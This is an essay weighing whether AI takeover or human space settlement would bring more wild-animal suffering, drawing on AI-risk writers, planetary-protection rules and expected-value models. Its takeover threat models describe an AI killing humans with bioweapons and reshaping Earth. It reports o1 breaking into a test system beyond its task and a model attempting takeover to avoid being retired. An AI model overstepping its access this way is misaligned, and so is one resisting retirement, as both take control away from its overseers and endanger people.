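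An AI would soon have little use for living matter as fuel. All the living matter on Earth holds roughly 2 × 10²² joules, which the Sun gives off in about 50 millionths of a second. But an AI that had not yet built anything in space might still find that energy useful. In the *Transcript* of a question session with the podcast Bankless, Yudkowsky says an AI could start settling the universe slightly earlier by first using up the easily reached energy on the Earth's surface.

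Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who replied to Soares, thinks rapid industrial growth would wreck the climate before anyone blocked out the Sun. A rough calculation supports him. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts, while the Earth absorbs about 120,000 trillion watts of sunlight. If an AI economy doubled its power use every year, with power from fusion or from space, its waste heat would reach a tenth of the absorbed sunlight in a little over nine years. That would warm the planet by at least 6 degrees, and by much more once the warmer air held more water vapour. Two more doublings would probably be enough for the oceans to start evaporating irreversibly.

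AI 2027, a 2025 scenario by a group of forecasters, describes growth about that fast. In the scenario, an AI covers prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, then kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. By 2035 it has rebuilt the Earth's surface as data centres, laboratories and particle colliders. Animals survive only as genomes and some brain scans in a memory bank.

### The price of sunlight

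Some people who want AI developed quickly argue that a superintelligence would leave the Earth alone because the solar system has so many other resources. Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, replies that having plenty doesn't make anyone generous, so a superintelligence would spare the Earth only if it wanted to. He compares the Earth's share of the Sun's light, about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, to the same share of Bernard Arnault's roughly 170 billion dollars. That is about 77 dollars, and Arnault doesn't give that to everyone who asks.

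A few gigawatts might satisfy an AI, so Yudkowsky also has to explain why it would want all the sunlight. He argues that companies train AI to be persistent because persistent systems solve harder problems and earn more money. In a 2024 security test, the program that OpenAI's o1 model was supposed to break into had failed to start. The model found a way into the system running the test and restarted the program so that it would output the answer. Yudkowsky expects that if a company built an easygoing AI, it or a competitor would soon build a more ambitious one.

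Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, agrees that an AI with no reason to spare people would kill them, but thinks a very weak reason could be enough. Keeping people alive would probably delay the AI's expansion by less than a month. Because galaxies are steadily moving out of reach, a month's delay would lose the AI about one part in 80 billion of those it could still reach. Leaving a gap in the solar collectors would mean giving up a far smaller share of its resources once it was using other stars, since the Milky Way alone has more than 100 billion.

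Yudkowsky and Christiano agree that sparing the Earth would take few of an AI's resources, but disagree about whether an AI would care even slightly. Yudkowsky thinks that making it care a little is as hard as making it care completely, just as somebody would have to write all of Windows 11 even for a computer that ran it only occasionally. Christiano expects an AI's preferences to be messy enough to include some small kindnesses. He points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about 100 dollars a year, and that people would spend much more on many things they hardly care about.

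Yudkowsky's comparison is convincing if the aim is a world where people flourish, because that is complicated to specify, but less so if the aim is only to leave one planet alone, which many crude kinds of concern might achieve. Greenblatt puts the chance of human extinction if AI takes over at about 25 per cent. One of his readers thought there was at most a 10 to 15 per cent chance that the AI would care about people at all.

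Wild animals are probably in more danger than these figures suggest, because an AI could keep humanity alive while destroying wild nature. Greenblatt notes that an AI with only a faint wish to keep people alive might boil the oceans and move people into a shelter, or scan their brains and run them as software. He guesses that preserving the Earth would take less than a billionth of the AI's resources, but that keeping people only as software might take a trillionth. Some of the possible reasons for sparing people don't apply to animals. For example, the AI might meet aliens who would reward it for keeping another intelligent species alive, but they might not care about wild animals.

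If all wild animals died, their deaths would be a small part of the effect. About 10¹⁵ fish are alive now, and at least that many die in an ordinary year. Unless the AI killed the animals in an unusually painful way, their deaths would add roughly a year's worth of suffering. The larger effect would be to prevent the lives of all the animals that could otherwise have been born over around a billion years.

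### If AI leaves nature alone

An AI might have reasons to kill people that don't apply to other animals. Soares argues that people who had built one superintelligence could build another, so the first would be safer if it got rid of them. Other animals couldn't build a rival, and an AI that killed people with a virus could leave nearly every other species unharmed.

An AI might also take control without killing anyone. People could hand over more and more decisions until they no longer had any say, a process often called gradual disempowerment. Farms, fishing and forestry might then continue much as before. If the AI also kept people from settling space, they couldn't take wildlife to other planets, and the AI would have no obvious reason to take any itself.

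The AI might decide to keep nature. *Epistle to the successor*, an essay addressed to a future AI, suggests that the AI might later discover a reason to want advanced living things on Earth. Destroying the biosphere and then recreating it could take more resources than preserving it. This is a reasonable argument for keeping some copy of the biosphere, but a memory bank like the one in *AI 2027* would serve almost as well as living nature and would leave the planet free for factories.

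Some people hope that AI will look after humanity the way conservationists look after nature. In *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people mostly protect the species they like. Many people defend pandas, but few noticed when the giant earwig died out. With better technology, people might also change the parts of nature that disgust them, for instance by altering parasites that eat their hosts alive so that they inject an anaesthetic first. An AI might likewise keep humans but remove whatever it found distasteful about them.

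Yudkowsky and Soares warn about what AI could do to people, but AI replacing humanity could be good for wild animals. An AI that disliked screaming or waste might remove much of the pain from nature. But an AI could just as easily find predators fascinating and breed more of them.

Nature would be safe only as long as every powerful AI left it alone. Greenblatt points out that if there were several powerful AIs and even one wanted rapid industrial growth, that growth would happen unless the others stopped it. An AI might also spare the Earth at first only because asteroids were easier to mine. Nature therefore seems more likely to be left alone for decades than for a billion years, unless whoever is in control values it or doesn't want to expand.

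### Opinions on whether animals would survive

In *Poll*, Jo_ (2025) asked EA Forum users whether the next existential catastrophe would probably end all animal sentience on Earth. Jo_ had been getting very different answers from people who work on existential risk, and the commenters were just as divided.

Michael Dickens thought there was a 90 per cent chance that such a catastrophe would come from AI, and an 80 per cent chance that an AI that killed all humans would kill all sentient animals too. Multiplying these gives 72 per cent, ignoring other catastrophes. He lowered his answer somewhat after another user pointed out that people can lose control without anyone dying. Tyler John thought an AI mining the whole planet for materials probably wouldn't work carefully enough to spare even the animals around volcanic vents on the sea floor, though he had first imagined that some might survive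 there. Even if it did spare them, most vent animals need oxygen that plants and algae produce, so they could not survive indefinitely without sunlight.

A user called GavinRuneblade thought that more than 98 per cent of animal sentience would probably end, but probably not all of it. An AI that cared about efficiency would have more useful things to do for a long time than search remote islands and ocean trenches for survivors. A few surviving fish could repopulate an ocean within centuries if it remained habitable.

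These are the opinions of a few people who chose to comment, and they disagreed about what counts as an existential catastrophe. *Quick polls on AGI doom*, from December 2025, had the same problems. Only 12 people estimated the chance that AGI would cause mass loss of life, and their median estimate was 15 per cent. Of the 21 people who answered another question, about 80 per cent did not count disempowerment alone as doom.

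In *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II*, Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh (2026) asked whether animal suffering would end if animals still existed after AGI. Some readers took this to mean all suffering, which would be almost impossible to end without eliminating animals. Tidmarsh explained that people who expected major action against factory farming and suffering in the wild were meant to agree. None of these polls gives a reliable probability that animals would survive a takeover.

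### If AI fails after killing people

An AI could also destroy humanity and then stop working, because today's data centres depend on people to supply power, replace chips and repair cooling systems. A commenter on *Quick polls on AGI doom* worries that a model trying to survive might attempt a takeover even with a poor chance of success, because developers usually retire their models quickly. Greenblatt adds that if there were many rogue AIs, one of them might benefit from releasing a pandemic.

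Human extinction followed by the AI's failure still seems the least likely of the four outcomes. An AI capable of killing everyone would probably know that it needed someone to maintain its hardware. For this to happen, it would have to make a serious mistake or not care what happened to it afterwards. If even a few thousand people survived, their descendants might rebuild within thousands of years. In *Human extinction's impact on non-human animals remains largely underexplored*, Jo_ includes this kind of failure because, like engineered diseases and nuclear war, it could leave the Earth with animals but nobody in control.

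If AI replaced humanity, the effect on wild animals would be much like that of a pandemic that infected only humans. Most farmed animals would starve or be killed by predators, and some dogs and horses would become wild. A nuclear war would do more damage, because smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and cool the planet for years. But many small mammals, fish and insects survived the asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs, and their descendants repopulated the planet. Unless an AI prevented a similar recovery, wild animals could outlive humanity by hundreds of millions of years.

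### How long the animals would have

The Sun slowly brightens as it ages, which will eventually end complex life on Earth. In a warmer climate, rain and rock remove more carbon dioxide from the air. If this process responds strongly to temperature, it will keep the planet cool but starve plants of carbon dioxide. If it responds weakly, plants will have enough carbon dioxide but eventually overheat.

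An influential 1982 estimate gave most plants only another 100 million years. *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (2024) raised the figure for land plants to between 1.6 and 1.86 billion years, assuming that rock weathering responds weakly to temperature or strongly to carbon dioxide. In *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere*, Haqq-Misra and Wolf (2026) examined both possibilities with a three-dimensional climate model and also got up to about 1.8 billion years.

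Animals will probably not last that long, because they need oxygen. *The future life span of Earth's oxygenated atmosphere* (Ozaki and Reinhard, 2021) estimates that oxygen will stay above 1 per cent of its present level for about 1.08 billion years, the average over many model runs with different assumptions. Oxygen then falls sharply, and mammals and birds would be the first to die out.

| Limit | Billions of years from now | Estimate by |
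|---|---|---|
| Oxygen falls below 1 per cent of its present level | 1.08, give or take 0.14 | Ozaki and Reinhard |
| Too little carbon dioxide for hardy plants such as maize | 1.35 | Haqq-Misra and Wolf |
| Too hot for most land plants (above 50 °C) | 1.68 | Haqq-Misra and Wolf |
| Too little carbon dioxide even for some desert and water plants | 1.84 | Haqq-Misra and Wolf |
| Too hot for all land plants (above 65 °C) | 1.87 | Haqq-Misra and Wolf |

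The oxygen estimate may be too short because it relies on a simpler type of climate model, which Haqq-Misra and Wolf found usually exaggerates how much a brighter Sun would warm the planet. A billion years is therefore a sensible round figure for how long animals could survive without help.

### Would there be more of them?

The total number of wild animals might not change much if people disappeared. Tomasik (2016), in *Humanity's Net Impact on Wild-Animal Suffering*, suspects that well-known reports of wildlife decline exaggerate the fall in total numbers, because they average across populations. If elephants declined by 80 per cent and mice did not decline at all, the average decline would be 40 per cent, but the total number of animals would hardly have changed because there are so many more mice.

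He prefers to start from how much food plants provide. One study found that changes in land use have reduced plant growth worldwide by about 5 per cent. Forests covered about 46 per cent of the land before industrialisation and cover 31 per cent now. If forest has one and a half times as many insects per hectare as other land, this loss alone would have cut insect numbers by 6 per cent. He cautiously estimates that insect numbers have fallen by about 10 per cent in total. If people have reduced animal numbers by 5 to 10 per cent, numbers would rise by about 5 to 11 per cent once the land recovered.

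That is still perhaps 10¹⁷ more insects. But Tomasik's evidence on insects comes largely from traps that catch flying ones, and nobody knows whether mites and springtails in the soil have declined. They are at least as numerous, so even the direction of the change is uncertain.

The answer could differ for larger animals. If people have reduced the number of wild birds and land mammals by 10 per cent, a full recovery would add about 20 billion. But Tomasik counts about 24 billion farmed birds and mammals, and nearly all of them would be gone. Jo_ notes that fishing may have increased the number of fish, presumably because people catch so many of the large fish that eat small ones, so there might be fewer fish if fishing stopped.

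Large mammals might also become more common. *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change* (Sandom, Faurby and colleagues, 2014) found that losses of large mammals over the past 132,000 years followed the spread of humans and their relatives. Mammoths won't come back, but elephants, bison and wild horses could spread into abandoned farmland. Grass that an elephant eats is not available to mice and grasshoppers, so the same land might support fewer animals with longer lives. That would be an improvement if most of the suffering in nature comes from animals that die young.

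### Another species like us

A billion years is long enough for another species to develop technology. It might farm other animals, invent new ways to hurt them, or settle space. Jo_ cites Tomasik's view that humans would probably be more compassionate settlers than the descendants of some other animal. That view is uncertain because humans are the only technological species we know of, and they invented factory farming.

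Some researchers describe the evolution of intelligence as a series of "hard steps", each so unlikely that it would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. If *n* such steps all happen within a habitable period of length *T*, the time left after the last one averages *T*/(*n* + 1). *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival* (2020) uses a period of 5.3 billion years, of which 0.9 billion remain. Those figures fit about five steps. If 1.8 billion years remain, two or three steps fit better, so a longer future for plants suggests that intelligence is somewhat easier to evolve.

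A successor to humanity would not have to repeat every step, because complex cells and large brains already exist. Nobody knows how hard the remaining steps are. If a clever animal takes 500 million years on average to produce a technological species, the chance that one appears within a billion years is 86 per cent. If it takes 10 billion years, the chance is about 10 per cent. As with sentience, we can't infer which figure is closer to the truth from the fact that a technological species evolved on Earth.

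### If AI takes animals into space

An AI wouldn't need to wait for evolution, and could begin settling space within years of taking over. It would have little practical use for biological animals, which need air, food and mild temperatures. But Tomasik's worry about simulated animals applies to an AI as well as to people. If the AI also destroyed the Earth's biosphere, no wild animals would be left in nature, though there might be simulated ones.

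The AI's interest in living things could also be a distorted product of its training. In AI 2027, the AI breeds human-like creatures that sit in offices and enthusiastically approve of everything it does, and that are to humans "what corgis are to wolves". Similarly, an AI that had learned to admire forests from human writing might make creatures that looked like deer but lived however it preferred. Soares thinks an AI is moderately likely to care slightly about something resembling humans, but expects it to replace us with a version it prefers.

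Such creatures might suffer less than wild animals do. If the AI mainly wanted the appearance of nature, it could use machines that felt nothing. A commenter on the poll by Brazilek and colleagues imagined robot animals that AI controlled so skilfully that nobody could tell them from real ones. But if the AI wanted real animals, or was studying how animals respond to danger, it might deliberately make them feel fear and pain.

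An AI that cares slightly about animals could spare the Earth, but it might also create wildlife on a huge scale. Suppose it will give up 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the light it collects for the sake of animals, which is about the share of the Sun's light that reaches the Earth. To protect existing animals, it only has to leave the Earth its sunlight. But if it wants more animals to exist, and uses the same share of the light from 100 billion stars, it can give Earth-like amounts of sunlight to 100 billion biospheres. Someone who thinks wild animals mostly have bad lives should therefore fear an AI that is slightly fond of nature more than one that is indifferent to it.

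## What could keep space expansion from spreading suffering?

If people stay in control, whether wildlife spreads will depend mostly on governments, space companies and AI developers. One treaty and one set of voluntary guidelines now cover the subject. Both were written to protect science, not the welfare of animals that might one day live on other planets.

### What the law protects

All the major space powers have joined the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. Its Article IX, reproduced in the American Branch of the International Law Association's *Article IX* (2023), requires states to explore other worlds "so as to avoid their harmful contamination" and to act with "due regard" to each other's interests. A state that fears another's mission will interfere with its own work can ask for consultations, but it has no veto. The treaty also doesn't define "harmful contamination", which the legal scholars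 Jonathan Wiener and Chase Hamilton criticise, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Future of Interplanetary Risk Regulation*.

COSPAR, the international Committee on Space Research, publishes a planetary protection policy to help states comply. COSPAR (2026) describes the policy as voluntary and not legally binding. The policy aims to keep missions from spoiling research into the origin and evolution of life, and to protect Earth from material that spacecraft bring back. The COSPAR panel in charge says on its web page that the policy does not protect celestial bodies "for their own sake". Any native life on Mars benefits because scientists want to find it. Neither aim covers animals that might descend from Earth's microbes.

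The policy sets a "period of biological exploration", during which avoiding contamination has high priority. For Mars, each launch starts a new 50-year period. For icy worlds such as Jupiter's moon Europa, the period lasts 1,000 years from the start of this century. Its purpose is to allow a first search for life, so once scientists were satisfied that Mars had none, the policy would give little reason to stop anyone growing moss there, and insects could follow a few centuries later.

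### What changed in 2025 and 2026

COSPAR approved its current policy in November 2025. The main change was to put icy worlds in a stricter category unless a mission team can justify a looser one.

NASA turned to Mars next. Cowing (2026), in *Planetary Protection Directive From NASA Administrator Isaacman*, reproduced an order from NASA's head, Jared Isaacman, to move away from detailed cleanliness procedures. As a baseline, each mission must have at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of contaminating another world with life that could survive and multiply there. COSPAR chose that figure in the 1960s because it was about the best that dry-heat sterilisation of spacecraft could achieve. Missions that look for life keep their existing requirements. Isaacman wants to "further reduce this threshold", which taken literally would make the 1 in 10,000 limit stricter, but most of the order is about speeding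 up exploration. He asked for recommendations by December 2026.

Cowing (2026) reported in *COSPAR Panel On Planetary Protection Endorses Proposed Update To The Mars Planetary Protection Policy* that COSPAR's panel backed a similar limit on 29 September, as an alternative to the existing rules. The proposal then went to COSPAR's governing Bureau for approval.

A limit on the contamination risk of each mission protects Mars less as the number of missions grows. If every mission carried the maximum risk allowed, 100 missions would have about a 1 per cent chance of contaminating Mars at least once, and 10,000 missions would have a 63 per cent chance. The calculations assume that Mars stays too cold and dry for most stray microbes to grow, so they would no longer hold if somebody warmed the planet.

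NASA (2026) set up an outside team to reassess these risks between September and November. *M-FORCE Tiger Team Meets To Modernize Planetary Protection* (Cowing, 2026) lists among its members specialists in microbes and planetary science, a law professor and a co-founder of Pioneer Labs, which wants to engineer microbes that could grow on Mars. The team's task is to estimate how likely contamination is, not to consider whether Mars should ever have animals.

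### Private missions

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes states responsible for what their companies do in space and requires states to authorise and supervise it. The United States has long had trouble showing how it does this beyond Earth orbit. In 2018 the National Academies raised concerns about a regulatory gap for private missions to Mars, and Tenorio (2023) argued in *Don't Mind the Gap* that the gap leaves the country unable to meet its treaty obligations.

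The American government is trying to close that gap with as few rules as possible. The Office of Space Commerce's *Department of Commerce Proposal Responding to Executive Order 14335 Section 5* (2026) offers companies an optional certificate for new kinds of missions, normally within 120 days. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes that officials must approve an application unless they find that the applicant probably won't keep its commitments, or that the mission threatens national security, international obligations or safety. The welfare of future animals isn't a ground for refusal, but officials could refuse a plan to seed Mars if they found it would breach Article IX. According to the office's *Space Commerce Certification* page, four participants joined a pilot in November 2026.

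Any such check depends on honest applicants. An Israeli lander carrying tardigrades crashed on the Moon in 2019, and the group that put them aboard later admitted that it had not told the lander's operator. Even if the group had disclosed them, COSPAR's policy would not have stopped the mission, because it sets no technical limits on one-way trips to the Moon.

The table gives a reading of how the present rules would apply to several projects. No court has tested any of these cases.

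| Project | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| A lander that might leak microbes on Mars | Acceptable if the estimated risk is within the limit |
| A private capsule that releases microbes on Mars deliberately | Probably a breach of Article IX while the search for life continues; the responsible state should refuse permission |
| Plants outdoors on a Mars that scientists consider lifeless | Unclear, because it depends on what "harmful" means |
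| Microbes sent to a planet of another star | The treaty applies in principle, since it covers all of outer space, but COSPAR's policy is about the Solar System |
| Fish or insects in a dome on the Moon | No technical limit; extra paperwork near the poles |

### Extending the rules to deliberate seeding

COSPAR could declare that deliberately releasing living things on another world counts as harmful contamination. It could justify this without mentioning animals, because seeding a planet would ruin the search for native life there. COSPAR's revision of its rules for icy worlds took about a year and a half from the first dedicated meeting to approval, so a similar change might be possible before anyone is ready to seed Mars.

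A rule that also covered lifeless planets would need concern for whoever might later live there as a third aim. That aim would be much harder to get adopted, because COSPAR's panel bases its advice on published research about contamination, and half its members represent space agencies. Wiener and Hamilton include terraforming among the risks that future law should address, and they want the rules to cover contamination between any two planets, not only to and from Earth. Both ideas could put deliberate seeding on the agenda, though Wiener and Hamilton's concern isn't animal welfare.

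Governments could act sooner through licensing. The Office of Space Commerce is inviting public comments on the application form for its certificate, so anyone can now request explicit questions about living cargo and plans to release it. Because the certificate is optional, the Federal Aviation Administration, which reviews payloads before launch, would have to ask the same questions.

A new treaty looks less promising. The Moon Agreement of 1979 requires its members to avoid disrupting the existing balance of the environment on other bodies in the Solar System, which seems to rule out terraforming. But the United States, Russia and China never joined it.

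### A moratorium

Soryl and Sandberg's proposed temporary ban on panspermia would need support from the same governments. Antarctica is a somewhat encouraging precedent. In 1991 the countries active there agreed to ban mining, require permits for bringing in non-native species, and remove their sled dogs by April 1994. They removed the dogs on time. The mining ban has also held, probably because hardly anyone had money at stake in Antarctic minerals. Nobody makes money from panspermia either, so a temporary ban should be easier to agree on now than after an industry develops.

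Enforcement would be harder than in Antarctica, where countries can inspect each other's bases. Nobody can inspect a capsule that left the Solar System years ago, so checks would have to happen before launch. This is feasible for now because only a few agencies and companies can send anything beyond Earth orbit. Those companies could also refuse in their contracts to carry organisms meant for release, without waiting for a law. This would stop a wealthy amateur, but not a government or a company with its own rockets.

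### Settling space without wildlife

People could also choose forms of settlement that have no room for wild animals. Wild Animal Initiative's science director, who has a side interest in astrobiology, told Graham that plans to settle Mars would worry him much more than plans to settle Venus. The surface of Venus is hot enough to melt lead, but some 50 to 55 kilometres up, the temperature and pressure are close to those on Earth, so settlers would live in floating stations. They would have no ground for planting forests and would probably bring few live animals.

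The reasoning is sound, but no serious programme to settle Venus exists for advocates to support. The Moon has the same advantage, and NASA and SpaceX already plan to build there first. Asking agencies and companies to keep settlements enclosed wherever they are would make more sense than arguing for a different planet. The time to ask is the next decade or two, while they are designing the first bases. High costs will favour small, closed habitats at first anyway. But a successful Moon base could make Mars easier to reach, and indoor settlers might still farm fish and insects in large numbers.

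If people create open ecosystems, they could leave out animals that might be sentient. The scientists who want to green Mars intend to stop at plants, so regulators would only have to turn that intention into a binding list of approved species. Keeping to the list would be harder, because animals can be carried along with approved species by accident. In the 1960s, researchers moved plants from South Georgia to Signy Island in the Antarctic to see whether they would grow. A flightless midge came with them, and in places its larvae now number tens of thousands per square metre. Plants should therefore be sent to Mars as clean seeds or sterile tissue, never in soil. For panspermia, the equivalent rule would allow only simple bacteria, which would make sentient descendants less likely but not impossible.

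### Animal welfare in AI developers' principles

AI systems may soon help design space missions and advise the governments that approve them, so some advocates want developers to include animal welfare in the principles they train models on. Developers could do this now, and Anthropic already mentions animal welfare in Claude's constitution. But there is little evidence that such a principle would affect a far more capable system's decisions about other planets decades later.

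Eckerström Liedholm argues that advocates shouldn't demand rigid rules for AI models, such as refusing to help plan any meal with meat. He draws on an interview with Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's values at Anthropic. She prefers guidance on how to judge a situation, because a model made to follow a rule even where it plainly does harm may learn the wrong lesson. He also advises against flooding the internet with synthetic text to change what models learn about animals. AI companies would probably resent this, much as Google resents attempts to manipulate its search results, and he thinks it is better to work with them openly.

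He worries more about human survival. An AI that obeys its developers may be easier to build safely than one that acts on an ideal morality. If advocates persuaded developers to try to build the second kind and they failed, everyone could die. Even if they succeeded technically, the AI might prioritize the welfare of copepods over that of people.

Developers could avoid much of this danger with a narrower principle, by training an AI not to help anyone start a new population of wild animals on another world without broad and informed consent. This rule restricts what the AI does and gives it no total to maximise, so killing people wouldn't help the AI follow it. It would still be hard to decide whose consent counts, and a company that wanted forests on Mars could train its own model differently.

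In their first large decisions about space, governments could grant permits that expire instead of permanent rights to remake a planet. Eckerström Liedholm notes that people who can't tell whether wild animals' lives are good or bad have a strong reason not to commit to a decision early. Temporary permits would help only if they expired before the animals arrived, because the animals would be hard to remove afterward.

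### How a campaign could backfire

Few people have heard of directed panspermia, and a campaign against it would introduce the idea to some who liked it. Similarly, Ayman al-Zawahiri of al-Qaeda wrote in 1999 that his side had become aware of biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easily they could be made. If publicity doubled the number of people trying to seed planets, the resulting rules would have to stop half of them just to return the risk to its original level.

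This is a reason to approach regulators and launch companies first, since a few dozen people there could close most of the gaps without a public campaign. It is a weaker reason to stay silent about terraforming, which is already well known and which no enthusiast could carry out alone. Greening Mars would take decades of public support, so open argument has time to work and is less likely to prompt a sudden launch.

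Advocates would also need to know what the public wants. The surveys that Eckerström Liedholm cites measure concern for animals, including wild ones, but people who pity a starving deer might still like the idea of deer on Mars. A useful survey would ask half its respondents about "bringing nature to Mars" and ask the other half the same question after telling them how most young fish die. If the two groups answered similarly, campaigners would learn that describing the suffering changes few minds, and that they should rely on arguments about science and cost instead.

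## Does this weaken the case for preventing human extinction from AI?

Someone who worries about wild animals could argue that preventing an AI takeover is good but less valuable than it seems, that nobody can tell whether it is good or bad overall, or that it is bad. It is easy to move from one of these claims to the next, but each needs different evidence.

Suppose someone who counts only people values human survival at +100. If they then estimate the effect on wild animals at −30, the total falls to +70, and AI safety may still be one of the best causes. If the effect could be anywhere from −500 to +500, and they have no grounds for picking a number in that range, they don't know whether the total is positive or negative. They should call the total negative only if they expect the effect on animals to be worse than −100, and even then it wouldn't follow that anyone should try to cause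 extinction.

### Adding up the difference

The comparison is between a future in which people stay in control and one in which AI takes over. The difference in value between them is

Δ = *H* + *F* + *E* + *S* + *D*

where each letter stands for a group's welfare under human control minus its welfare after a takeover:

- *H*: humans
- *F*: farmed animals
- *E*: wild animals on Earth
- *S*: wild animals on other worlds
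- *D*: digital minds

A project that lowers the chance of a takeover by *r* is worth *r* × Δ, leaving aside its other effects. If it cuts the risk from 10 per cent to 9.9 per cent, *r* is 0.001 and the project is worth a thousandth of Δ. Its value has the same sign as Δ however small *r* is.

*H* is very large if a takeover would kill everyone, and smaller if it would leave people alive without power. *F* is probably negative, because farms exist only as long as somebody runs them. *D* could be larger than everything else combined, but nobody knows whether most digital minds would be happy, or whether they could feel at all. The two wild-animal terms are just as uncertain in size, but comparing them doesn't require knowing exactly how much a fish suffers.

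### One Earth against many

Let "one Earth" be all the suffering Earth's wild animals would go through if left alone for as long as the planet can support them. Assume for now that their lives are bad on balance, and that an AI takeover would leave them alone and create no others. Let *c* be the chance that people, if they stay in control, end the suffering on Earth, and *q* the chance that they create *N* similar biospheres and never help the animals there. On average, human control then removes *c* Earths of suffering and adds *qN*, so it is worse for wild animals than an AI takeover whenever *q* is greater than *c*/*N*.

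If people are certain to succeed on Earth, the threshold for the chance of spreading is 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of new biospheres. With 1,000 new biospheres, a more than one in 1,000 chance of spreading outweighs complete success on Earth. If people have only a 10 per cent chance of succeeding there, the threshold falls to one in 10,000.

The result is so lopsided because, as Eckerström Liedholm points out, Earth cannot have fewer than zero animals. People can at most end the suffering on one planet, but they could seed a great many planets with life or simulate a great many animals. He thinks this matters mainly to people with suffering-focused views. Someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally, and thinks wild lives are as likely to be good as bad, would give a thousand new biospheres an expected value of zero.

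The argument also relies on small chances of enormous outcomes. The earlier illustrative estimate, a 0.045 per cent chance of three million Earths, is far above the threshold, but most of its inputs were invented. Nobody can tell whether the chance of something like this is one in a million or one in a billion, and the answer may depend on which it is.

The assumption that AI would leave nature alone is doubtful too. Let *k* be the chance that a takeover ends animal life on Earth, and *M* the average number of new biospheres the AI creates. Expected suffering, measured in Earths, is (1 − *c*) + *qN* under human control and (1 − *k*) + *M* after a takeover. The starting case in the table uses invented values of 50 per cent for *c*, 1 per cent for *q*, 100 for *N*, 60 per cent for *k* and zero for *M*.

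| Assumption | Earths of suffering, human control | Earths of suffering, AI takeover | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1.5 | 0.4 | +1.1 |
| People are certain to end the suffering on Earth | 1.0 | 0.4 | +0.6 |
| People never take animals into space | 0.5 | 0.4 | +0.1 |
| People never take animals into space, and AI leaves Earth's animals alone | 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| AI has a 2 per cent chance of creating 100 biospheres | 1.5 | 2.4 | −0.9 |
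| 300 other planets already have suffering animals, and people have a 1 per cent chance of helping them all | 298.5 | 300.4 | −1.9 |

A positive difference means more suffering under human control. The difference is positive in the third row, even though people never take animals into space, because the AI is more likely to destroy Earth's wildlife than people are to relieve its suffering.

If wild lives are good on balance, the starting case reverses, because destroying Earth's animals would be a terrible loss and new biospheres would be a gain. If people left Earth's animals as they are, human control would lead to an average of two flourishing Earths, compared with 0.4 after a takeover.

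The last row assumes that only people would help animals on other planets. In his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tomasik considers whether an AI spreading through the galaxy might wipe out any wild animals it found. If their lives are bad, this would also end their suffering, and human control would lose that advantage.

### Could happy people and digital minds make up for it?

Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz included wild animals in their 2018 defence of preventing extinction, *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*. They first imagined people like us spreading through space with farmed and wild animals much like today's. In their model of this future, the total was positive if they weighted each creature by its number of neurons, and negative if they used the square root of that number.

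In a simplified example, this choice decides whether humans or fish count for more. A human has about 86 billion neurons and a zebrafish about 10 million. If moral weight is proportional to the number of neurons, one human matters as much as 8,600 zebrafish. If it is proportional to the square root of that number, one human matters as much as 93. With 1,000 zebrafish for every human, the humans would count for nearly nine times as much as the fish by the first method, but the fish would count for nearly 11 times as much as the humans by the second. Nobody has shown that either method measures how much a creature can feel.

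Brauner and Grosse-Holz also expected fewer animals per human in the future than today, even if people terraformed planets. That may be right, but the number of animals can rise even as the ratio falls. Earth now has roughly 125,000 fish per person. If settlers terraformed 1,000 planets, each with ten billion people and 10,000 fish per person, the ratio would fall by more than 90 per cent, but there would be 100 times as many fish as today.

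They relied more on an argument about what future people would want. Some people enjoy cruelty, but far more would like others to be happy. If their descendants had very powerful technology, they would probably use more of it to create happiness than misery, and they could create happiness very efficiently by designing digital minds to be happy. Wild animals on new planets would suffer as a side effect of people's wish for nature, and nobody would have designed them to suffer as much as possible.

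Suppose a civilisation spent 99 per cent of its resources in ways that caused one unit of suffering per unit spent, and 1 per cent on minds that produced 1,000 units of happiness per unit spent. For every 100 units spent, the total would be 1,000 − 99, or +901. Someone who counted suffering 20 times as heavily would score the same future at −980. So a small share of spending on happy minds could outweigh the suffering caused by the rest, but only for people who think that much happiness can make up for that much suffering.

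Factory farming is a counterexample. People wanted cheap meat and did not especially want chickens to suffer, yet the chickens have suffered enormously as a side effect. Brauner and Grosse-Holz used this example themselves, and concluded that human settlement of space looked good on most views that judge the world by its inhabitants' welfare, though not on an "overwhelming majority" of them.

They called efforts to prevent extinction "robustly positive" only for causes other than AI. Efforts to prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war would also prevent smaller disasters that might leave the survivors with worse values and more conflict. They estimated that this increases the long-term benefit by about half. It adds little to the benefit of work on AI risk, because they considered a misaligned AI more likely to kill everyone than to cause a partial disaster. But they thought such work was probably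 good even on a very pessimistic view, since the AI would be likely to settle space itself and might create digital minds without caring how they felt.

### DiGiovanni's critique

In 2021 Anthony DiGiovanni, who researches how to reduce future suffering, wrote a long reply to Brauner and Grosse-Holz. He agreed that the distant future matters enormously, but disputed that happiness can always make up for suffering. His main moral argument uses the Very Repugnant Conclusion.

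In one hypothetical world, ten billion people have wonderful lives, each worth +100, for a total of one trillion. In another, 20 billion people experience nothing but agony, at −100 each, and four trillion have lives barely worth living, at +1 each. The second world's total is two trillion, so a classical utilitarian must prefer it. DiGiovanni found that very hard to accept. On the stronger suffering-focused views, no number of mildly pleasant lives could justify the agony of the 20 billion.

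Counting suffering more heavily doesn't avoid the problem. If each unit of suffering counted ten times, a utilitarian would still reach the same conclusion given enough barely good lives. To rule out that conclusion completely, one has to say that some suffering is so bad that no amount of mild happiness outweighs it. But then a nearly perfect world with a tiny chance of one such agony would be worse than a mediocre world with none, which is also strange. DiGiovanni acknowledged this objection but replied that other theories also have problems with tiny probabilities. Both views seem to have implications that are hard to accept.

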